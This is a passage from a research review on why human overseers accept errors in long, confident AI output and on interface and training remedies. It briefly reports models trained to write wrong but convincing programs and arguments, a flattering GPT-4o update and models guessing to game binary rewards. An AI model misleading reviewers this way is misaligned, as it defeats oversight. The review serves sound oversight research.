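The evidence about confidence is less clear than that suggests. In the first task, judges estimated how large a prediction's error was. In the fairest comparison, they saw all of the underlying data, with or without an explanation of it. With the explanation, their accuracy was 39.2% and their confidence was 3.92 out of 5. Without it, their accuracy was 41.7% and their confidence was 3.81. Neither difference was statistically significant. The judges were also two now-outdated models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond.

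### Style as a cause, and whether expertise protects

Among the studies of people, the politeness experiment by Pak and colleagues comes closest to showing that style alone changes how many errors people accept, and in that experiment gentler wording reduced the number. The harm that length does to review is an inference from its effects on confidence and on the time left for checking. That inference is reasonable for reviewers with a fixed amount of time, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. It is weaker for reviewers who can run a decisive test regardless of the text.

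The direct evidence on whether expertise helps is discouraging, even though an expert has more ways to check a claim and less need to judge it by its wording. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and were no harder to persuade in those by Jones and colleagues. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, and a study of 86 programmers could have missed a moderate benefit. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced evaluators but did not compare them with beginners, so their results show that experience isn't enough but not whether it helps.

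How a reviewer works may matter more than her years of experience. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. When the programmers thought an assertion was wrong, they usually tried a specific example that would break it. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they used intuition, which accounted for most of the 11 mistakes in the exercise. But they may have used intuition for the hardest items, so it may not have caused the mistakes.

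People may check more when they have to answer for a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias. That favours professional overseers over the volunteers in most experiments. But more effort helps only if the check can expose the error. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had relevant skills, money at stake and the means to run the code. They still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, because those programs could pass the simple tests the students wrote.

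## Interface and procedure changes that reduce deference

A remedy that only makes reviewers stricter also makes them reject some good work, so the better remedies help them tell wrong outputs from right ones or give them more time to check. Researchers have tested quite a few remedies, mostly on members of the public judging short answers, with mixed results.

### Wording that matches the system's confidence

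In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right than the text people read. One remedy is to match the wording of each answer to that confidence, using uncertain language when it is low.

The researchers tested this by simulation. Their participants had read explanations that began "I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever the model's real confidence. The researchers went back through the data and kept only the judgements where the wording happened to fit this rule:

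$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{not sure} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the model's internal confidence, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are cut-offs the researchers chose by optimisation (the exact values made little difference). In the judgements that remained, people were much better calibrated than people who had read the default explanations. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with Bayes factors from 6.5 to more than 100.

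Matched wording therefore helps people discriminate between the model's right and wrong answers, but it did not make participants more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that the model was probably wrong without knowing the right answer. This limitation is serious for someone who needs an answer, but less so for an overseer, who can send the work back.

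Matched wording can't expose a mistake that the model is confident about. It also requires the developer to prompt the model twice, once for the answer and its score and once for the explanation. Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler but may not work. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

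Even hedges that carry no information can help under some conditions. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. For some participants, the researchers had the system hedge a random half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

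| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. If we treat these estimates as simple averages, the hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from about 67% to 52% and barely affected acceptance of right ones.

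The hedges probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was about the same for both kinds of answer (75.7% and 73.6%), so a system that sometimes hedges may make people more careful in general. They spent no longer on the questions, but they were less willing to use the system again.

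The experiment suited hedging unusually well. Half of the answers were wrong, so extra suspicion was likely to help, and anyone who rejected a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question automatically had the right one. If a system is right 95% of the time, hedges placed at random will mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

A later experiment showed less benefit from more precise information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a score for the main claim and for each argument supporting or attacking it. A third saw each word shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned it, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

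Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. This may be because the probability of a word depends more on whether the model might have phrased things differently than on whether the claim is true. An answer with little shading could then look as if it had been checked. The researchers also note that models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident, and they deliberately did not select answers with good scores, so the scores shown may have been too poor to help.

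### Evidence in place of explanations

A system can show what its answer is based on instead of describing how sure it is. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. An AI system had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some of these facts with plausible false ones, leaving about 70% of the answers correct, and asked 162 people to judge the answers.

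One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group had an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
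| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion ($c$) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The last four rows are rough calculations from the published averages, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. For the explanation group, for example, the share of wrong answers accepted is

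$$\frac{0.865 - 0.808 + 0.3}{0.6} \approx 0.60$$

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that tracked only accuracy and speed might well choose the explanations. It would then let through more than twice as many errors as it would with the full article. Sensitivity was nearly the same in all three groups, which suggests the explanations mainly made people more lenient. Participants who read them also trusted the original system more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article), though they did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the passages or articles.

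The passages gave people most of the benefit of the full article in about 28% less time. But people rejected more correct answers with the passages, perhaps because they rejected whatever the three paragraphs didn't confirm. The extra time with the full article helped most on lists and summaries. The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers such as a location.

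The explanation group couldn't open the article, so their only evidence was an argument for the answer. The researchers had also told them that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. People who believed this had good reason to accept more answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of presenting a one-sided argument as a check, and a more honest label might do less damage.

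Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with clickable sources, or with both.

| The answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
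| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so they improved discrimination. Whether to include an explanation alongside the sources depends on how good the system is. Let $a$ be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose people would go on accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Sources alone produce more correct final answers when

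$$0.734a + 0.318(1-a) > 0.799a + 0.231(1-a)$$

which is true when $a$ is below about 57%. A system that is right more often than that produces more correct answers with the explanation included, although people also accept more of its errors. An overseer whose main job is to catch rare, expensive errors might still prefer to have only the sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click and about 20% for those who had no sources. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). The sources were real and mostly relevant, whereas invented references could make a false answer look more credible if nobody opens them.

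Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would help reviewers with long documents, where the conflicting statements may be pages apart. It would not catch false arguments that are consistent throughout, which the reading-comprehension model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to produce.

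### Disclaimers and verification buttons

The simplest remedy is a line of text warning that the system can make mistakes. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Those who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

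More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's data, but the result was much the same without them. An experiment this large would probably have detected a moderate effect. However, the chatbot's information was correct, so the result doesn't show how a disclaimer affects whether people accept errors. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite research in which disclaimers about a model's limitations did reduce excessive trust. A general disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so at best it makes people stricter about all of them.

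Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* experiment, in which a chatbot gave false health advice in a more or less conversational style, also tested verification buttons. They randomly gave people a small warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, a button they had to click to continue, or nothing. According to McVerry, nearly half of those with the optional button checked the answer. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked.

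People who chose to click may already have had doubts, which would explain part of the difference. All the advice was false, so the experiment didn't test whether checking also reassures people about true answers, as a good tool should. But nearly half of the people offered the button clicked it, which is encouraging since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. Participants saw the button with only one answer, in a study about testing a new assistant. A reviewer who sees it 50 times a day would probably click less often, or click without reading if clicking is compulsory.

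### Judging first and stopping to think

Other remedies change what the reviewer has to do before accepting the output, but not the output itself. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. An influential 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which predates today's chatbots, reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the paper for several of their proposals and for a warning that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

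In one procedure, the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's, to prevent anchoring. People with firm views are harder to sway, but a reviewer can record a judgement she doesn't hold firmly. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants recorded an answer first, and most of those who felt unsure still abandoned it.

Judging first can also entrench the reviewer's mistakes, because someone committed to a wrong answer may reject a good correction. It also takes a lot of time when the output is long. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a programmer can't write a 2,000-line change in order to review one. She could instead spend a few minutes writing down what the change must do and which parts of the system it shouldn't touch, which gives her a standard that doesn't come from the agent's description.

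Another version interrupts the reviewer with a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. However, participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so a company choosing between the two based on user feedback would have picked the less effective one.

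This is one of the more relevant trials for overseers of agents, because a plan is persuasive prose that people have to approve before work starts. A prompt about assumptions may work because it directs attention to what the plan leaves unsaid, which smooth writing tends to hide. The prompt might stop working after a month of daily use, since people could learn to answer it as automatically as they approve permission requests.

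Any procedure that starts after the reviewer has seen the answer has to overcome the reviewer's reasonable expectation that the answer is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of oversight procedures and concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who can see the output of a system they know is usually correct.

### Claim lists and limits on length

If long text leaves reviewers too little time for checking, the obvious remedy is to shorten it. An interface could list the claims that matter and show the details only when the reviewer asks for them.

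In the earlier example, a reviewer who read 250 words a minute and had ten minutes for a 1,500-word report could check only four of its ten claims. Suppose the interface instead gives her a 200-word list of the claims, with about 130 words of detail available for each. She reads the list in 0.8 minutes and takes about 1.5 minutes to read the details of each claim and check it, so she can check six. A plain 300-word report would let her check eight, if it contained everything she needed for each check.

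The calculation assumes that the list is complete. If the same system writes the report and picks the claims, the faulty claim may be among the details she never opens. Short text can also mislead by omission, as the incomplete comments did in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues.

Villavicencio and colleagues came closest to testing claim lists, with a layout that broke an answer into a main claim and separate arguments, each with its own score. The layout did not improve accuracy, and people who used it checked less. They had an estimated 32% chance of opening a link, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and a 25% chance of running a web search, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. People who used the layout were also less confident in their own answers, so they don't seem to have been complacent,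 but they looked for reassurance inside the tool.

That layout rearranged an answer without shortening it, so it doesn't test the time saving. It does suggest that readers can rely on a tidy structure instead of checking, even when the structure was meant to make checking easier. A list might avoid this if it linked each claim to the passage or test result that would settle it and showed no score from the model.

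The evidence for a simple limit on length is also indirect. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, shorter explanations lowered people's confidence without improving their discrimination. So a shorter answer may make a reviewer somewhat stricter, and it certainly saves her reading time, but she benefits only if she spends that time checking. A limit can also remove the reasoning in which an expert would have found the mistake. (Developers can also train models to write shorter answers, which raises different problems.)

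### A second AI as critic or opponent

A reviewer who can't judge an answer might ask another model to criticise it. An experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The second model was told to defend the answer, and people accepted about 60% of the errors presented with its comments. Despite its instructions, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, so a model that defended every answer might have done more harm.

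Telling the second model to object would remove that bias but create another, because the model would always look for something to criticise, even in right answers. Its objections are therefore more useful for choosing which answers to check than for deciding which to reject. In an invented example, a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the second model objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 27 of the 90 right ones. A reviewer who believes every objection rejects 27 right answers to stop 8 wrong ones. If she uses the objections only to decide what to check, she checks 35 answers instead of 100 and can still find 8 of the 10 errors.

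In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. AI researchers have proposed this as a way to supervise systems that know more than their overseers. The researchers hope that a false argument is easier to see through when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws. Confident, fluent prose should also sway the person less when both sides use it.

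Early results are modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of a real effect. Highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable than less confident ones, which would help an overseer decide when to look further. With weaker AI models as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines.

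Judges who start below 50% accuracy have plenty of room to improve, so a gain after a debate doesn't show that debate beats other kinds of help. Showing that requires a comparison with a single AI adviser, which may argue for either side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made this comparison with people who held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and concluded that debate helps people judge such claims. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, but AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people did better, at 78.5%.

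Debate seems to help people more than it confuses them, at least on questions with two clear sides. Its main drawback is the reading time. Two 600-word arguments take almost five minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before the reviewer has checked anything. A reviewer can't read a debate about every claim in a 40-claim report, so somebody has to choose which claims are worth debating. A compromise is to have one model set out the case for and against an answer. Irons and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

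### Proposals for cognitive scaffolding

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no single change will be enough and propose a combination they call cognitive scaffolding. Developers would build in pauses, questions and explicit approval before consequential actions. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. The proposals draw on earlier research into automation and attention, but nobody has tested the whole package on people who oversee AI agents.

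Some of the ideas should reduce how much reviewers have to read. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking for permission at every step. Software could check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Both would leave reviewers more attention for the decisions that matter, although a larger batch is harder to review properly.

Employers could learn the most by planting known errors in the agent's output and seeing whether reviewers catch them. This measures reviewers' performance directly, whereas approval rates and time spent don't show whether the approved work was right. The test needs a fair number of errors, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. An employer could also plant the same errors in terse and wordy versions of the output and give them to different reviewers,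 which would measure the effect of style in real work, as no laboratory experiment can. The employer would have to remove every planted error before anybody used the work.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how review time and approval rates change, and whether an agent's prose becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed could leave a document open longer without reading it.

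They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines, by arguing that approving an agent's actions demands much more than judging a search result. It does, but people may still improve with practice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted a bad adviser less when they learned the correct answers. Quickly telling reviewers which of their approvals were mistakes may therefore be as valuable as any pause or prompt.

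### From short answers to long reports

Almost none of this research used text as long as the plans and reports that agents write. The explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were under 180 words, and those used by Steyvers and colleagues were typically even shorter. Researchers have tested hedges, verification buttons and the claim layout on chatbot answers to single questions. In the test by Irons and colleagues, the passages supported extracted facts of no more than a sentence or two. The assumptions prompt has been tested on AI-written plans. The 2021 work on forcing functions predates the chatbots that this report is concerned with.

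Some of these remedies may work less well than others on long reports. A hedge at the top of a ten-page report doesn't tell the reader which page to doubt, so the wording would have to match the system's confidence in each claim. In the one trial that gave separate claims their own scores, people checked less. Longer reports also cite more sources, and people who ignore one link are unlikely to open 40. Passages from the original document look more promising, because a reviewer can see the evidence for whichever claims she decides to check without clicking a link.

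Researchers also haven't tested whether a remedy removes the effect of style specifically. A test would compare terse and fluent versions with and without the remedy to see whether the gap in acceptance shrinks. Steyvers and colleagues used both long and short explanations, but their main results for matched wording combine all the lengths. A remedy that lowers acceptance of terse and fluent errors equally would still help, though people would continue to accept fluent errors more often.

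## How training rewards long, confident answers, and how to change it

Developers can change how a chatbot writes, rather than only rearrange or annotate its answers in an interface, because much of its style comes from preference training. If the raters, who are also overseers, favor answers for being long or sounding confident, the reward model learns to do the same, and the trained model writes more such answers. Overseers who later check its work are then reading text that training has selected to appeal to people much like them.

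### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers commonly assume that each answer has a score, $r$, and that a rater's choice between two answers depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the chance that the rater chooses it is 73%, and with a 2-point lead it is 88%. The developer fits the reward model so that its scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible.

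Now suppose that raters respond to length as well as quality:

$$r = \text{quality} + \beta \times \text{length}$$

In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.5 per 100 words. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores 1 point higher and wins 73% of comparisons. If the longer answer's quality is 0.5 points lower, it still scores 0.5 points higher overall and wins 62%. The raters' choices alone don't show whether they were wrong to favour length or sensibly wanted more detail, so the reward model rewards length either way.

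The next step makes the preference stronger. The developer trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. A small $\tau$ lets the model change a lot. If the old model wrote the short and the long answer equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.2, the example works out as follows:

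| Quality of the long answer | Raters prefer it | Trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the short one | 73% | 99% |
| 0.5 lower | 62% | 92% |
| 1 lower | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 lower | 38% | 8% |

So with $\tau = 0.2$, a worse answer that wins 62% of comparisons can make up 92% of what the model writes. That value of $\tau$ is invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but any $\tau$ below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference in this example. Confident wording would become more common in the same way if raters favored it.

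### Evidence from 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. It used three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and machine-generated choices for a chat assistant. The models had 7 billion parameters and are long outdated.

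| | General questions | Stack Exchange | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On the general questions it hardly rose, so almost all of the model's increase in reward came from writing longer answers.

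The human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model turned this into a strong correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how reward models learn. The model learned very little from most pairs of answers and made confident predictions for only a few of them. Those predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including when they were wrong.

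The researchers also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges standing in for people preferred the length-only model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal preference training. On the other two tasks, the length-only reward did slightly better than the normal one. This can't be fully explained by any preference the judges may have had for length, because they preferred the longest of eight answers from the original model only 48% of the time, although it was longer than the length-only model's average answer. Rewarding length seems to have made the model more descriptive as well as wordier.

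This is strong evidence that preference training favoured length, but it doesn't show that raters were making a mistake, since they may have wanted the extra detail. There is more direct evidence of a mistake for confident wording.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

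A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This could be partly because better answers justify more assertive wording. But factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did, probably because errors are harder to spot. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would penalize it less for a confident mistake than for an honest refusal.

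The instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their own checks were not an unbiased standard. Their evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is weaker still. Llama 2 13B, which had a lot of preference training, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good, but those models differed from it in many other ways.

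Neither study tested whether the full loop leads to worse review. Wen and colleagues came closer by finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of style.

### Do current models and rankings still favour length?

Chatbots were still adding unnecessary text in early 2026, but by very different amounts. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, such as a question about the capital of Australia. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and then counted how many extra characters each model used:

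$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of reply} - \text{length of shortest sufficient reply})$$

The wordiest models had a median excess length roughly ten times that of the most concise, so chatbots don't have to be long-winded. The test provides little evidence about the reports and plans that overseers read, because it's much harder to agree on the shortest sufficient version of a ten-page plan.

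Borisov and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate, and models tended to write them when they were uncertain. If this is still true of newer models, overseers should treat padding as a weak sign that an answer may be wrong.

Developers use AI judges to rank models and to supply preferences for training. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models as judges of spoken answers. In pairs that people had rated as ties, every model preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

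*Judging the Judges* (2026), a newer test of text judges, had more encouraging results. It gave five AI judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12, where a positive score would mean favouring padding). Answers can also be longer because they are more complete, so the study also compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Claude preferred the complete version in 96% of those 25 pairs. A judge can therefore value completeness without rewarding padding, although Claude did this better than the other four.

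Some judges may now reward apparent informativeness instead. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined AI judges that compare answers about an image. When the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When that share rose to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently relied on how informative an answer seemed, without checking it enough against the image. A human overseer who is impressed by detail can make the same mistake.

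Reward models still give higher scores to longer answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between score and length was about 0.27 to 0.37 for three reward models on a recent benchmark. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since complete answers are often longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that can raise a reward model's score.

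People don't always vote for the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from 140,000 votes on a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. It selects pairs in which the user preferred one answer even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. It uses these pairs to test whether a reward model can identify the plainer answer as the winner. The pairs don't show how often users prefer the shorter answer overall, because the paper selected them for that outcome.

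A high popularity ranking also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Giskard, a French AI-testing company, found that the models users rated most highly were not necessarily the ones least likely to make things up (Dora, 2025, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*). OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too much. Neither the company's standard tests nor its measures of user preference had detected the problem (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*).

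Length still influences many of the tools developers use to train and rank models, though simple padding now has less effect on some judges. It's harder to tell how much length bias went into the leading models, because their developers generally don't publish their reward models.

### Removing length from the score

A leaderboard can correct for length after the votes are in. The organisers estimate how much each extra word raised the chance of winning, and then calculate what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long:

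$$\text{observed: } \sigma(s_A - s_B + \beta\,\Delta L) \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength apart from length and $\Delta L$ is the difference in length. In the invented example, the longer, lower-quality answer won 62% of comparisons. The correction lowers its win rate to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, introduced a correction for answer length. According to Borisov and colleagues, it made the leaderboard harder to manipulate with extra words and brought its rankings closer to those based on users' votes, though those votes may also be biased towards length. If longer answers won partly because they contained useful evidence, the correction can also take away credit that a model earned by supplying it.

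The same subtraction can remove the effect of length from a reward model's scores, but an estimate of that effect from one set of answers may be wrong for another. *One Bias After Another* tested such a correction on a new kind of answer. The correction made the problem worse in one reward model, raising the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44, and made no significant difference in two others.

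Another approach is to change the data before training. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. This worked very well on the Stack Exchange data, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after normal training, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little from those raters except a preference for longer answers. On the chat data, the reward model's scores tracked length almost as closely as before.

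### Penalising length during training

A developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and penalize each extra word. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the model's reward did not rise during training on two of their three tasks. On the third, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred the shorter answers to those of the normally trained model only 44% of the time.

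Lamparth and colleagues got a length penalty to work and then looked for side effects. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the reward

$$r' = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

for $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, repeating each version with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also became overconfident in the probabilities it stated, and it answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. With no penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible.

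They call this reward bias substitution. It can happen because features of a text go together. Suppose that before training a model's answers divide up like this:

| | Flat wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 10% |
| Long | 10% | 40% |

Half of the answers have flat wording. If every long answer then loses 1 point, with $\tau$ at 0.5, the formula for the ideal result of training predicts that the ratio of long to short answers will fall to $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, of its earlier value. Short answers then make up 88% of the total, and flat wording rises from 50% to 73%, although the penalty depends only on length. This invented example shows only one way the problem can arise. The experiment doesn't establish why the model became overconfident.

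A developer who checked the corrected reward on a fixed set of old answers wouldn't see the problem, because it appears only in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show it had worked. They advise using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and accuracy together. The direct evidence of harm comes from one very small model, but following the advice is a small burden compared with releasing a model whose answers are brief and wrong.

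Changing a model's tone can also cause problems that standard benchmarks miss. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. According to the review, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and they agreed with false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

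### Rewarding calibrated confidence

When software can check a model's answers, developers often give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. Even a wild guess has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, and sounding sure doesn't lower the score.

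Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states its confidence, $q$, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, the same squared gap that showed how little an overconfident stock adviser's forecasts were worth. It gives the following rewards:

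| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that reports 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36, while one that reports 95% gets about 0.24. Reporting the true chance gives the highest average reward. If that chance is $p$, honest reporting gives an average reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

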